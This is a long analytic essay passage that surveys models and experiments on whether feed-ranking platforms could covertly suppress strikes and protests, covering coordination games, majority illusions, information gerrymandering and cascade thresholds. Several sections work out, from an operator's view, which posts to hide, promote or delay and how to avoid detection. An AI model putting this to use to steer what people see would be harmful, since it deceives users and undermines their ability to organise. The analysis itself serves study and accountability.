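In the model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack in any period while the regime stands. They can't see how many others attacked, but they can all see whether the regime survived. If the first attack fails, it becomes common knowledge that the regime is stronger than the cut-off below which that attack would have succeeded. Nobody will then attack unless they expect enough others to join, so it is always possible that no further attack happens.

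Whether people can attack the regime again after a failed attempt depends on what they believed at the start and what they learn in the meantime. If they began by thinking the regime weak, no further attack follows the first failure. If they thought it very strong, and each keeps gathering private information, further attacks eventually become possible, though the model doesn't predict when they will come or how many there will be. Periods when no attack is possible alternate with periods when one may or may not occur, even though the regime's strength never changes.

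However, in this second case none of these attacks can bring down a regime stronger than 1 − t. With t = 0.5, the regime of strength 0.7 would survive any number of uprisings. When Angeletos and colleagues add public news in every period, that protection disappears. Any regime with a strength between 0 and 1 can then fall in any period if the news about it is bad enough. On this account, a society without public signals could have repeated protests that never succeed against the stronger regimes.

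In a further version of the model, people receive rough information about how many took part in past attacks. A failed attack that was larger than expected suggests that the regime is weaker than people thought, and another attack can follow at once. An operator who hid turnout figures would remove this effect without hiding that a protest took place.

### When someone tampers with the signals

So far, the private estimates have been inaccurate but not manipulated. In a 2013 model, the economist Chris Edmond let the regime secretly push everyone's estimate of its strength upwards, though doing so takes effort. Citizens in the model know that regimes have reasons to exaggerate, but they can't work out how much to discount, because a strong regime and a weaker one that is exaggerating can look the same. If signals are precise enough, the manipulation makes the regime harder to overthrow. Having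 more separate sources makes it easier to overthrow, unless controlling many sources takes little more effort than controlling a few. A ranking system may well be such a case, since one piece of software selects what millions of people read.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who pushes the estimates down while the regime pushes them up. Their citizens are naive and take whatever they see at face value, which probably exaggerates the power of propaganda. When t is 0.5 and the regime is right at the cut-off, the two sides make equal efforts, which cancel out. (Their abstract says that a regime on the brink refrains from propaganda, but their formula gives it a positive amount.)

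They also assume that a share, a, of the population, called partisans, will always attack. This raises the cut-off from 1 − t to a + (1 − a)(1 − t). With t = 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if 20% of the population are partisans, and it takes 40% to bring down a regime of strength 0.7.

This only works because the other citizens know how many partisans there are. If they were unaware of the 20% and had very accurate private estimates, they would attack only regimes weaker than about 0.5, as before. The partisans would turn out against a regime of strength 0.55 and lose, because they could not win alone. So hiding a committed minority would save regimes with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6, even though the minority kept protesting. This resembles Chwe's militants, who marched alone when the moderates could not hear from each other.

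Tampering can also create a public signal by accident. Lukyanov and Makhmudova mention the 2020 Belarusian election, in which the official result gave President Lukashenko more than 80% of the vote. The figure was so implausible that it arguably set off the mass protests that followed. Voters who doubted it knew that everyone else had heard it too.

Both models limit the regime to shifting everyone's estimate by the same amount. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) studies a defender of the regime who can choose any policy for what citizens learn. This is closer to a platform that picks an audience for each post.

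### Is there really no shared signal in a feed?

Ova assumes that feeds leave people with no public signal, which is false if taken literally. Users of the same app can still see trending lists and view counts, hear the same news and notice the same crowds. He supports the assumption by citing Chwe's *Rational Ritual* and the shift from public squares and broadcasting to feeds, but he doesn't measure how much people's feeds overlap.

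The assumption doesn't have to be literally true for his argument to work, though, as long as the remaining shared signals are imprecise enough. Under the condition on precision, if those signals reveal the regime's strength with a typical error of 0.5, which is half the width of the range that matters, private estimates with an error of up to about 0.63 are enough to leave only one outcome. Vague shared signals would therefore change little, but a precise one could matter.

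A trending list is a public signal only if everyone in the country sees the same list and knows it. A personalised list may look just like a shared one but show a user only what people like her are reading. Most users can't tell which kind they have, so even a shared list may not create common knowledge.

View counts do carry some shared information. Everyone who sees a strike call with two million views sees roughly the same number and knows that the others can see it. But the number doesn't show who the viewers are, how many of them agree or how many live in the country. As Ova puts it, feeds make individual actions more visible and hide the denominator. A count could be more useful to a group as small as the ten warehouse workers. If a post in a group open only to them had nine views besides the author's, everyone who saw the figure would know that the whole group had read the post.

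News such as election results and sudden price rises reaches nearly everyone by several routes at once, including television, family and shop queues, so no ranking system can easily turn it into a private signal. But a slow decline in wages, like Egypt's shrinking loaf, has no single moment that everyone notices, so people depend more on their feeds to learn whether others are angry about it.

Crowds are probably the sharpest signal, because coming out takes effort and can be dangerous, and the people in a square can see one another. Angeletos and Werning find that when people can observe one another's actions, several outcomes remain possible, much as they do with a market price. *Coordination and Social Learning*, a study of a regime-change game played over time, finds that people even overreact to such public information, because each wants to do what the others will do. But a crowd has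 to gather before anyone can see it, and those who stay at home may learn of it only through their feeds. Someone who watches a clip of a full square knows that many people came, but she can't tell whether her neighbours have seen the clip too.

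## How far can a platform move participation by choosing each post's audience?

In the regime-change game, people see noisy signals that nobody tailors to them individually. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, study a platform that picks the audience of every post but can't delete, edit or invent anything. They find exact limits on how far it could push total participation up or down.

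Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are each deciding how many hours to spend on a picket line. Each is either keen or reluctant and knows only their own type. They all know that a person is equally likely to be keen or reluctant. Each writes one post about the dispute, either supportive (worth 1) or unsupportive (worth 0). A keen worker's post has an 80% chance of being supportive, and a reluctant worker's has a 20% chance.

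The mood is the number of supportive posts, including those a worker hasn't seen. Her ideal number of hours is the mood, plus one if she is keen. But she also wants to do about as much as the others, so she tries to keep this loss small:

(1 − α) × (her hours − her ideal hours)² + α × (the average squared gap between her hours and each colleague's)

The coordination weight α lies between 0 and 1. Near 0 she follows her own ideal, and near 1 she cares almost entirely about matching the others. In the general model, separate weights set how much mood and type affect her ideal, and here both are 1.

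The platform knows who is keen and who is reluctant, but it chooses each post's audience before anyone writes. Each user then sees the posts in her feed and how many other people can see each one. She uses each post to judge both the mood and how likely its author is to take part. A supportive post raises her estimate of both, which makes her more inclined to take part herself.

### What one post is worth

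Chitiva and Hernández prove that the game has a single equilibrium. In it, a user counts each post she hasn't seen at its average value, here 0.5. She counts a post she has seen at a value between that average and what the post actually says:

F = [α(n − 1 − r) × average + (1 − α)(n − 1) × post] / (n − 1 − αr)

Here n is the number of users and r is the post's reach. With four workers and α = 0.5, a supportive post has these effects:

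| Reach | Value that those who see it act on | Hours it adds to the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (author only) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 3 (everyone) | 1 | 2 |

The last column is the number of people who know the post, including its author, multiplied by how far each moves from 0.5. It leaves out the effect of what the post reveals about its author, which is smaller and grows with reach in the same proportion.

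If only Cleo sees Ana's supportive post, she knows that the mood is better than expected, but also that Ben and Dan haven't seen the post and won't act on it. Since she wants to keep her participation close to theirs, she holds back a little. When all four have seen the post, nobody has this reason to hold back.

The third reader therefore adds as much to the total as the first two together, so hiding the post from one person out of three undoes half of the platform's gain from circulating it. In a very large group, halving the audience of a post that everyone would have seen cuts its effect by two-thirds when α = 0.5 and by about 91% when α = 0.9. People who care a lot about matching one another are very sensitive to whether a post is nearly public or only half public.

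### The highest and lowest totals

To maximize participation, the platform shows every keen user's post to everyone and keeps every reluctant user's post private. To minimize it, the platform does the reverse, showing everyone the reluctant users' posts and keeping the keen users' posts private. No other choice of audiences produces more participation than the first arrangement or less than the second.

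Suppose Ana and Dan are keen, and Ben and Cleo are reluctant. With α = 0.5, the formulas give an expected total of 10 hours if nobody sees anyone else's post. The network with the highest total raises this to about 12.3 hours, and the one with the lowest cuts it to about 7.7. If the picket needed nine hours of cover to turn lorries away, the choice of audiences would probably decide whether it worked. In a workforce of a thousand with the same mix, the platform could move the total by about 30% either way.

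The four workers' wish to act alike explains little of this range. Without it (α = 0), the two networks would still give about 8.2 and 11.8 hours. Most of the effect comes from workers judging the group's mood from a lopsided sample. The coordination weight matters more for a post that reaches only some of the group, as the table shows.

In the earlier warehouse example, by contrast, all four workers are keen, but each believes that a colleague is as likely to be reluctant as keen. The expected total is 16.2 hours when they all see one another's posts and 11.6 when they see none. The platform has no reluctant posts to promote, so hiding everything gives the lowest total. Chitiva and Hernández prove that complete visibility and complete isolation give the same expected total only when the share of keen people matches what everyone believes. Hiding people from one another therefore suppresses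 action when there is more support than they think.

An operator who wants less participation can also leave keen users' posts alone and promote reluctant users' posts. If people think half the population is keen, making one keen user's public post private lowers total participation as much as making one reluctant user's private post public. If they think only a fifth is keen, hiding the keen post lowers participation four times as much as promoting the reluctant one, because a supportive post is more surprising. Promotion may be safer for the operator, since a keen user who checks her own reach would find nothing wrong.

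### Many networks with the same total

There are 4,096 ways to decide which of four users sees whose posts. But Chitiva and Hernández show that total participation depends only on how many people see each post, because every reader of a post gives it the same weight. If the platform shows Ana's post to Ben instead of Cleo, Ben's hours change by as much as Cleo's would have. That leaves 256 combinations of reader counts, many of which give the same total. For one set of values they examined, the 4,096 networks gave only 55 different totals.

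In Chwe's model, moving one link turns the square into the kite and takes the group from no strikers to three. In the picket-line model, the same move would raise the combined effect of four supportive posts from 4.5 hours to 4.85, and only because it gives Ana a third reader and leaves Dan with one. Participation changes gradually in the picket-line model because people choose how much to do instead of whether to act. Which model fits better depends on the action. Donating or working to rule can be partial, while going on strike is closer to yes or no.

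Networks with the same total can affect users very differently. In one example, the platform shows a reluctant user's post to only one reader, and the total falls by the same amount whoever that reader is. If the reader is a keen user, people's actions move closer together, by 3.7% or 6.7% depending on which keen user it is. If the reader is the other reluctant user, they move 13.7% further apart. Chitiva and Hernández suggest that a regulator could require the platform to use whichever of the networks with the same total is best for users, since the platform would lose nothing.

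Hiding some posts can produce higher welfare, measured as the sum of all users' payoffs, than showing everyone everything. In one example, a group has five keen users and one reluctant one, but each expects the others to be evenly split. The keen users do less than they would like because they underestimate one another. Hiding the reluctant user's post makes them think the mood is better than it is, which partly cancels the first error. Each keen user gains 0.17 and the reluctant user loses 0.71, so the sum rises slightly.

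This is a weak argument for muting minorities. The gain disappears if we compare outcomes before anyone knows who will be keen, and at these values it occurs only if the minority has at most four people. With three users of each type, everyone also gains when each group sees only the other's posts. Users then judge the mood less accurately, but the two groups' actions move closer together, which makes conforming easier. Both results depend on users wanting to act alike. If they don't (α = 0), full visibility lets each user take her ideal action.

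### What the model takes for granted

The model's result depends on assuming that users infer nothing from which posts they are shown. Suppose the four workers knew that the platform was showing only the posts of reluctant users. Ana would see posts from Ben and Cleo but none from Dan, and would conclude that Dan was keen. She would learn more from the missing post than from reading it, because a post matches its author only 80% of the time. Chitiva and Hernández defend the assumption by pointing out that users of large platforms can't observe the algorithm, but they acknowledge that their equilibrium fails without the assumption. The lowest network therefore works only while its rule stays secret or users don't know whose posts are missing.

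The platform also has to know everyone's type, which it infers from past behaviour. If it misjudges one user in five, the lowest expected total in the picket-line example rises from 7.7 hours to about 8.6. But real ranking systems can use a post's content to choose its audience, which the model rules out. A platform that promoted every unsupportive post and hid every supportive one, whoever wrote it, could bring the expected total down to 6.2 hours.

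People in the model do not choose what to post. Real users might exaggerate to encourage others or stay silent out of fear, which would make their posts weaker evidence of what they will do. Users would also need to see a reliable reader count, which many platforms don't show. Chitiva and Hernández present no experiment of their own. They cite other work, such as a field experiment on X, as evidence that feeds can influence people at all.

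### When most people's contacts give the wrong picture

In the picket-line model, people misjudge the mood because they treat the posts they see as a fair sample. Network researchers have separately studied this mistake as the majority illusion, in which the majority among a person's contacts differs from the majority in the whole network.

Suppose a platform controls which posts five workers see. Ana, Ben and Cleo want to strike, and Dan and Eve do not. Ana, Ben and Cleo each see posts from Dan and Eve but not from one another, so each supporter sees only opposition. Dan and Eve see posts from the other three, so only they have evidence that most of the group wants to strike. If each supporter will join only when at least three workers, counting themselves, will strike, the strike has exactly enough support but doesn't happen, because no supporter can see that support.

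*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) introduced the idea to explain the opposite effect, in which a rare behaviour looks common and spreads. In its first example, three of 14 people have adopted a behaviour. If the three are in certain positions in the network, each of the other 11 sees that at least half of her contacts have adopted it, but if they are in certain other positions, none of the 11 does. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a real network of friendships at a karate club. If eight particular members out of 34 held an unpopular belief, all but two of the other 26 would find it among at least half of their friends.

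A minority view can look like the majority view because well-connected people appear in many others' circles, so their views are counted many times. Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% had some trait. When a few people had a huge number of links and tended to have the trait, 60–80% of the population could see it in most of their contacts. The effect was much smaller when people had similar numbers of links. On a real map of links between political blogs, a trait held by 20% of blogs could appear to 60–70% of them to be held by the majority, provided the best-connected blogs had it. The researchers assigned the traits themselves, so these figures show what the networks make possible, not what anyone believed.

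Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* that if opinions are scattered at random, the probability that most people are under such an illusion shrinks to zero as the network grows. If opinions instead depend on how many links a person has, the probability still goes to zero in networks where links are random, but it can approach certainty in networks that have a few very popular members, as many real ones do.

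This matters for strikes and protests because prominent people may have more to lose by supporting them. A feed dominated by managers, officials and sponsored celebrities could make a discontented population look satisfied, whether or not the operator intended it. Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2023), in *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions*, give a small example in which everyone sees mostly red contacts. Changing two links gives everyone an even split of red and blue contacts, and changing two more gives everyone a blue majority. They also prove that opinions can be placed on any network so that more than half its members see something other than the true overall result, if an even split counts as a wrong impression.

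### Rigging a vote by arranging the polls

*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) shows that skewed samples can change what groups do. The experiment recruited 2,520 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted four minutes and had 24 players in two parties of 12. Players could keep changing their voting intentions while watching a poll of some of the others. If a party ended with more than 60% of the vote, which takes 15 of the 24 votes, its members received a payoff of 2 and their opponents 0.5. If neither party did, nobody earned anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win, but preferred losing to deadlock.

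In the basic version, each poll covered three players from each party. In the others, the researchers changed who appeared in whose poll but kept every player's influence equal by having each appear in the same number of polls. Information gerrymandering means arranging these polls so that the vote tilts one way, much like drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes its votes.

For example, in an arrangement with the same degree of bias as theirs, six purple players see only other purple players, which wastes purple's influence on its own supporters. The other six purple players and all twelve yellow players each see four yellow players and two purple. As a result, 18 of the 24 polls project a yellow win, although the parties are equal in size and every player appears in six polls.

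| Who sees whom | Average vote for the favoured party | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | None favoured (48% for yellow) | 55% |
| Polls that favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | None favoured (51% for yellow) | 15% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Bots placed evenly for both parties | None favoured (50% for yellow) | 0% |

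The favoured party also won more often than its opponent when the polls were skewed, and took up to 67% of the vote. The bots, which always backed their own party, shifted votes significantly, but the difference in wins could have been due to chance. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, about half the players switched sides when a poll projected a win for the other party. Players were swayed even though they knew that their polls covered only part of the group.

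The third row of the table may matter more for protest than the second. When both parties saw mostly their own side, neither gained an advantage, but the share of games that reached a decision fell from 55% to 15%. Someone who benefits from the status quo could therefore prevent an agreement between two groups, such as unions that would have to strike together, just by keeping them from seeing each other.

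The experiment measured voting under made-up loyalties and small payments, and the players who gave way changed sides, whereas the warehouse workers never change their minds. Stewart and colleagues also found significant imbalances in real networks. These appeared in six of eight European legislative chambers, based on which members sponsored bills together, and in online political discussion before the US elections of 2004, 2010 and 2016. The online imbalance favoured Republicans in 2004 and 2010 and Democrats in 2016. The imbalances in these real networks were as large as those that moved more than 10% of votes in the model and experiments. They describe the shape of the networks, and don't show that any vote changed or that anyone arranged them.

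### How hard is it to choose the right links?

Finding the best links to cut or add can be very hard, even for someone who controls the whole network. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues, 2019) models an operator who wants one candidate to win and can remove or add links between users. Some users send out news for or against candidates, and others may pass it on. The researchers prove that, under a standard assumption about what computers can solve quickly, no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the best possible result in every network. In most versions of the problem, this holds even if the operator can change any number of links. Knowing the best solution for a nearly identical network doesn't help either.

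A strike may be an exception to the difficulty of choosing which links to change, which is presented as good news for democracy. If there are only two options and all the news concerns one of them and points the same way, an operator who can change any number of links has an easy solution. She removes every link if the news hurts her side and adds every possible link if it helps. The problem becomes hard again when she can change only a few links. An operator who wants to stop a strike call can therefore do it crudely, without any calculation, and the difficulty protects people mainly against interventions that change the fewest links and are hardest to notice.

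Even that protection is limited, because the proofs concern the worst case and an operator only needs a method that works well enough on her own network. *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (Chiyomaru and Takemoto, 2022) simulates such a method. Simulated people repeatedly adopt opinions from their contacts, and a link's weight sets how much influence a contact has. In a feed, the weight could correspond to how often a contact's posts appear. At the start, 80% hold one opinion. In each round, the attacker slightly strengthens links to contacts who hold the other opinion and weakens the rest.

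Targeted changes of 1% to the weights of network links brought nearly everyone to the minority opinion in simulated networks of 1,000 people, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The targeted changes worked better in larger networks, and similar ones also reversed the majority on a map of friendships among 4,039 Facebook users. But the method needs up-to-date knowledge of everyone's opinion and many rounds, 1,000 in these cases. The simulated people also have no convictions and simply copy their contacts. The simulation is better evidence of how slow drift in tastes could be steered than of whether a worker with a grievance would forget it.

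### People who hide their views

In the cases so far, people show their opinions and someone else decides who sees them. But people also misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this can keep an unpopular regime in place, because each person who pretends to support it adds to the pressure on everyone else. He uses it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

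Falsification makes a misleading feed much harder to correct. Suppose the five workers in the majority-illusion example all begin by posting honestly. Dan and Eve oppose the strike and always say so, because opposing it is safe. A supporter posts her support only while she can see at least one other supporter, and otherwise posts that she is content. Ana, Ben and Cleo support the strike but see only Dan and Eve, so all three start posting that they are content. Dan and Eve used to see three colleagues supporting the strike, and now see all three claiming to be content.

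If the platform then showed everyone's posts to everyone, all five workers would see no complaints. No supporter would have a reason to speak up, and an inspector who examined the feeds at that point would find nothing hidden. If the workers had seen everything from the start, each supporter would have seen two others, and all three would have kept expressing their support. In this example, the operator has to restrict what people see only until the supporters start hiding their views.

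However, falsification also deceives the operator. A platform that infers people's types from their behaviour would class Ana as reluctant and, if it wanted to keep participation low, show her posts to everyone. If she later changed her mind and called for a strike, that post would also go to everyone unless the platform checked its content first.

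## What do cascades show about where a movement stalls?

In the last example, supporters fell silent because none of them could see another supporter speaking up. In a cascade, by contrast, seeing some people participate leads others to join. The chain can stop at one person who doesn't see the participation that would have prompted her to join.

The standard example comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). There are 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever happens, one will join if one other person is rioting, one if two others are, and so on up to a person who needs all 99 others. Granovetter counts only other people, so his thresholds run from 0 to 99 instead of 1 to 100. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

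If the person with a threshold of 1 doesn't see the window break, she stays put. The person with a threshold of 2 then sees only one rioter and stays put too, so the riot ends with one participant. If only the person with a threshold of 60 had missed the first rioter, the riot would have stopped at 60 participants. In Granovetter's variation, everyone sees everything, but someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The riot again ends with one participant, and he imagines newspapers reporting a lone troublemaker and a crowd of solid citizens.

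Less artificial crowds can be just as sensitive. In each round of Granovetter's model, people riot if their threshold is no higher than the number already rioting. If the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve around an average of 25, about four people end up rioting when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly all do when it is 13.

### How easily does the chain break?

As described earlier, Chwe replied that this fragility depends on one-way communication. *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009) compares two groups of ten, where each person's threshold includes herself. In one group the thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. If the two people with a threshold of 2 assure each other that they will act, the other eight follow in turn. In the other group the thresholds are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, with two people at 10, and nobody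 can start unless all ten agree to act together.

De Jaegher also finds a network that works for any mix of thresholds. In it, the members of a committee as large as the group's highest threshold all hear from one another, and everyone else hears from the committee. An operator would want to break up the committee, but its members are probably the people most likely to have one another's phone numbers and so be able to keep in touch another way.

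Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in people's behaviour also makes cascades less sensitive to small gaps. They point out that, without it, a hundred people who share the same low threshold will wait forever for somebody else to throw the first rock. Suppose that, in the square where one person missed the first rioter, each of the 99 bystanders has a 1% chance per hour of joining on impulse. The chance that at least one joins within the hour is then 63%, and any one of them is enough to restart the cascade and bring in everybody.

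### When one contact is not enough

A simple contagion, such as a disease or gossip, spreads through a single contact, while a complex contagion requires contact with several participants. People may hear about a strike from one colleague but join only after several have. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who sometimes copy their contacts and sometimes choose whatever benefits them most, without building in either kind of contagion. New norms that require little sacrifice spread like simple contagions in populations with little conformity, while those that require more spread like complex contagions in conformist populations. There is some evidence of the same difference online. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites research in which political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources,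 while ordinary content often spread after one exposure.

Which links matter depends on how many participating contacts people need before they join. In a simple model, people stand in a ring. Each hears from the two nearest people on each side and joins once two contacts have joined. If two neighbours start, the next person along hears from both and joins, and the action travels all the way round. These links are clustered, meaning that a person's contacts also hear from one another. A long tie connects people whose contacts don't know each other. Someone on the far side of the ring with one long tie to the starters hears from only one participant and doesn't join.

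*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) reports an experiment with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and received an e-mail whenever a buddy registered for a health forum. Six networks were clustered, meaning that a person's buddies were often each other's buddies, and six matching networks had the links shuffled at random while everyone kept the same number of buddies. After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the shuffled ones, and registration had spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after e-mails about two different buddies than after one, and a third e-mail increased the likelihood a little more.

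Shuffling the network is close to what an operator might do. Participants could see only their own buddies, so they couldn't tell which kind of network they were in. But shuffling reduced participation by less than a third, and registering for a free forum carries no risk.

Later models cast doubt on how generally clustering helps action spread. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, gave people in a similar ring a small chance of joining after seeing only one participant. When that chance was above about 0.7% in a simulated network of 1,000 people, replacing half the links with random long ones made the action spread faster. In their mathematical results, moving a few links slows the spread but moving many speeds it up, so an attempt to slow a movement by rewiring its network could backfire. The turning point is roughly the square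 root of the population, or about a thousand links among a million people.

In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) explain why the results vary. In one example, three people with six contacts each start a behaviour. They reach 14 others at once in a random network but only six in a clustered one, where more of those reached hear from several starters. Wan and colleagues varied the chance of joining after hearing from too few participants and the chance of joining after hearing from enough. Even under the conditions that favoured clustering most, clustered networks did at least 5% better in only 22% of the combinations. They did better mainly when almost nobody joined before hearing from enough participants and almost everybody joined afterwards. A strike in which a lone striker gets sacked may well fit this pattern, but the simulations can't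 show whether it does.

Similar people also need to find one another. *Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) simulates a movement that people start by forming small coalitions, which act only if every member agrees. Grouping people with similar interests helped coalitions form, and adding long ties sometimes prevented it. If half the population is keen, the members of a random group of four are all keen only about 6% of the time. A feed that mixed keen and reluctant people for the sake of balance could therefore keep a movement from starting. But in the vote experiment by Stewart and colleagues, two groups that saw mostly their own side rarely reached a decision, so separation may help a movement start and then stop it from winning over anyone else.

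### How large a minority is enough?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, later tested how large a committed minority must be to change what everyone else does. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one.

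In the five groups where the committed minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more committed person than the one that failed. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group.

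Each person in this experiment saw only her own partner's choices, and the convention still changed, so a public signal isn't always necessary. But the penalty for a mismatch was small and the next round offered another chance, whereas someone who strikes alone may not get a second chance. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal, and their model predicts a somewhat higher threshold where people are attached to the old convention. They also note that governments can plant committed minorities, and mention China's paid online commentators.

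An operator who controlled the pairings could presumably keep a 25% minority from making up 25% of anyone's encounters. The experiment didn't test this.

### When one person can set off a large cascade

In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts worked out when a single starter can trigger a large cascade in a random network. In his model, each person joins once a certain share of her contacts have joined. For some people, one participating contact is enough. A large cascade is possible only if each of these easily triggered people who joins sets off, on average, more than one other.

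Suppose everyone has five contacts and joins once 20% of them have. One participating contact is then enough for anyone, and each new participant has four other contacts to set off, so the condition for a large cascade is easily met. To prevent one, an operator hiding participants at random would have to block more than three-quarters of the instances in which someone would see a contact taking part.

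Adding contacts is much easier. If everyone had a sixth contact, one participant would make up only 17% of a person's contacts, too few to trigger anyone, so participation would not spread from a single starter. Siegel (2009), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, likewise found that extra ties can lower participation, particularly among people who need a lot of encouragement. This gives an operator another reason to promote the posts of people who aren't taking part, but only if users decide by the share of their contacts who are. Someone who joins once two contacts have would be unaffected.

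### What protests on social media look like

Data from real protests can show whether people join after their contacts do, but it is hard to tell whether their contacts caused them to join. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) tracked 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 messages around the Spanish protests of May 2011, which brought tens of thousands of people into the streets of 59 cities. They measured what share of the accounts each user followed had already posted about the protests when that user first did.

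These shares were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, with small peaks at 0 and one-half. The researchers treat them as approximate thresholds. But about 98% of the users in the data had posted by the end, so the shares would also have been spread evenly if the same people had joined in random order without influencing one another.

The study also found that most users, apart from the early ones, tended to join after a burst in which many of their contacts had joined within a short time. This suggests that an operator might weaken recruitment by delaying posts without hiding any. But a burst can also occur because everyone is reacting to the same news. The researchers had no data on people's exposure to offline media and couldn't separate influence from the tendency of like-minded people to follow one another. They did find that press coverage after the first big demonstration did not lead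 significantly more people to join without pressure from their contacts.

Early participants were scattered across the network, so an operator couldn't have picked them out by their position. Most chains of messages died quickly, but the users who set off long ones were easier to find because they tended to be at the network's centre.

Large cascades of any kind often spread more by broadcast than by a chain of people passing something on. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measured the shape of cascades in a billion sharing events on Twitter. Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. In a cascade of eleven people, it is about 1.8 if ten share the post directly from one account, and 4 if they pass it along in a line. Popular posts took every shape between these extremes, but their structural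 virality was usually low, and most of a post's popularity came from its largest single broadcast. Limiting a few big accounts would therefore cut total reach the most, though their owners may be the users most likely to notice.

In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (2015), Barberá and colleagues studied Twitter messages about several protests and found that the many users who posted little together added about as much to the potential audience as the committed core did. An operator could thus remove a large part of a movement's audience by slightly reducing the reach of people who posted once or twice and never checked the response. This is an inference from who followed whom, since the study didn't observe what anyone saw.

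Ties among participants also seem to matter for attending in person. *Social Networks and Protest Participation* (Larson et al., 2019) compared Twitter users who attended the Charlie Hebdo march in Paris in January 2015 with users who had shown interest but stayed away. Those who went had more ties to one another, including more mutual ties and more contacts in common. This may be because friends persuaded one another to go, or because people who go to marches befriend one another.

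Online activity doesn't always lead to street protest. *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) simulates online tension and street protest feeding each other, and some of the simulated online flare-ups never become protests.

All these studies begin with a movement large enough to study. Siegel warns that looking only at successful movements can lead researchers to overgeneralise about the role of networks. The problem is worse for hidden suppression, because a strike call that reached only four people would leave almost no data, and it would look the same whether a ranking system had hidden it or nobody had cared. Comparing it with the Spanish protests would require a record of failed calls and who had been shown them, which only the platform would have.

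### How much would an operator have to hide?

Where a movement stalls depends mostly on how many participants each person could see if the ranking system hid none of them. Suppose someone will join once she has seen two of her contacts taking part, and the system shows her each participating contact with some probability, independently of the others.

| Contacts taking part | Chance she sees at least two, if each is shown 80% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% of the time |
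|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 97% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | More than 99% | 89% | 34% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99% | 62% |

A person who joins a movement only after seeing two contacts take part is easiest to stop at the start. When only two of her contacts are participating, hiding each of them a fifth of the time stops her more than a third of the time. Once ten are participating, hiding half of what they do makes almost no difference. An operator would therefore have to intervene early, before anyone could be sure there was a movement to suppress. Overlapping groups also make suppression harder, because they give each person more participants to see.

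Repeated posting also makes it more likely that she sees enough of her contacts taking part. If four contacts each post on five different days and each post has a 20% chance of appearing, the chance that she sees at least two of the four rises from 18% to 89%. This depends on the system making a fresh choice for each post. If it consistently buries some people's posts, those people can post every day without being seen. In simulations by Wan and colleagues, behaviour also spread less in both kinds of network when people influenced their contacts for a shorter time, as when newer posts quickly push a "like" out of view.

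A movement's organisers can be another kind of weak point. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (Alvisi and Tesconi, 2026) traces the Telegram chats behind the Italian protests of October 2026 against low wages and rising living costs. When a WhatsApp community reached its membership limit, one account created a national chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. The network grew to 19 chats, all tied to six administrators, and the founder was the only human administrator of eight of the chats. Ten days after the first chats opened, thousands of people demonstrated in several cities.

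On 20 October, the national chat and 14 of the regional ones became inaccessible, which the administrators blamed on Telegram. They opened a new national chat within hours. It had 2,325 members when the researchers collected its data, while a more radical splinter chat, created two days before the closure, had 9,533. Few observed members belonged to both, and the split had begun before any chat closed, with a dispute over the movement's direction and tactics. We can't tell from this case how the protests would have gone without the closure. But members could tell that the chats were gone and knew to look for new ones. If the same chats had only stopped appearing in recommendations, newcomers would hardly have noticed.

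## Does being connected online bring more people into the street?

Usually it does, judging by the best comparisons between places with more and less access to a network. Economists have found that access to a social network increased protest in Russia, as did microblogs in China and mobile phones in Africa, though in Africa only when the economy was doing badly. These studies measure the effect of connectivity, meaning whether people can reach and observe others through a network at all, while the suppression claim is about curation, meaning how a ranking system selects what each connected user sees.

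### Following a founder's classmates

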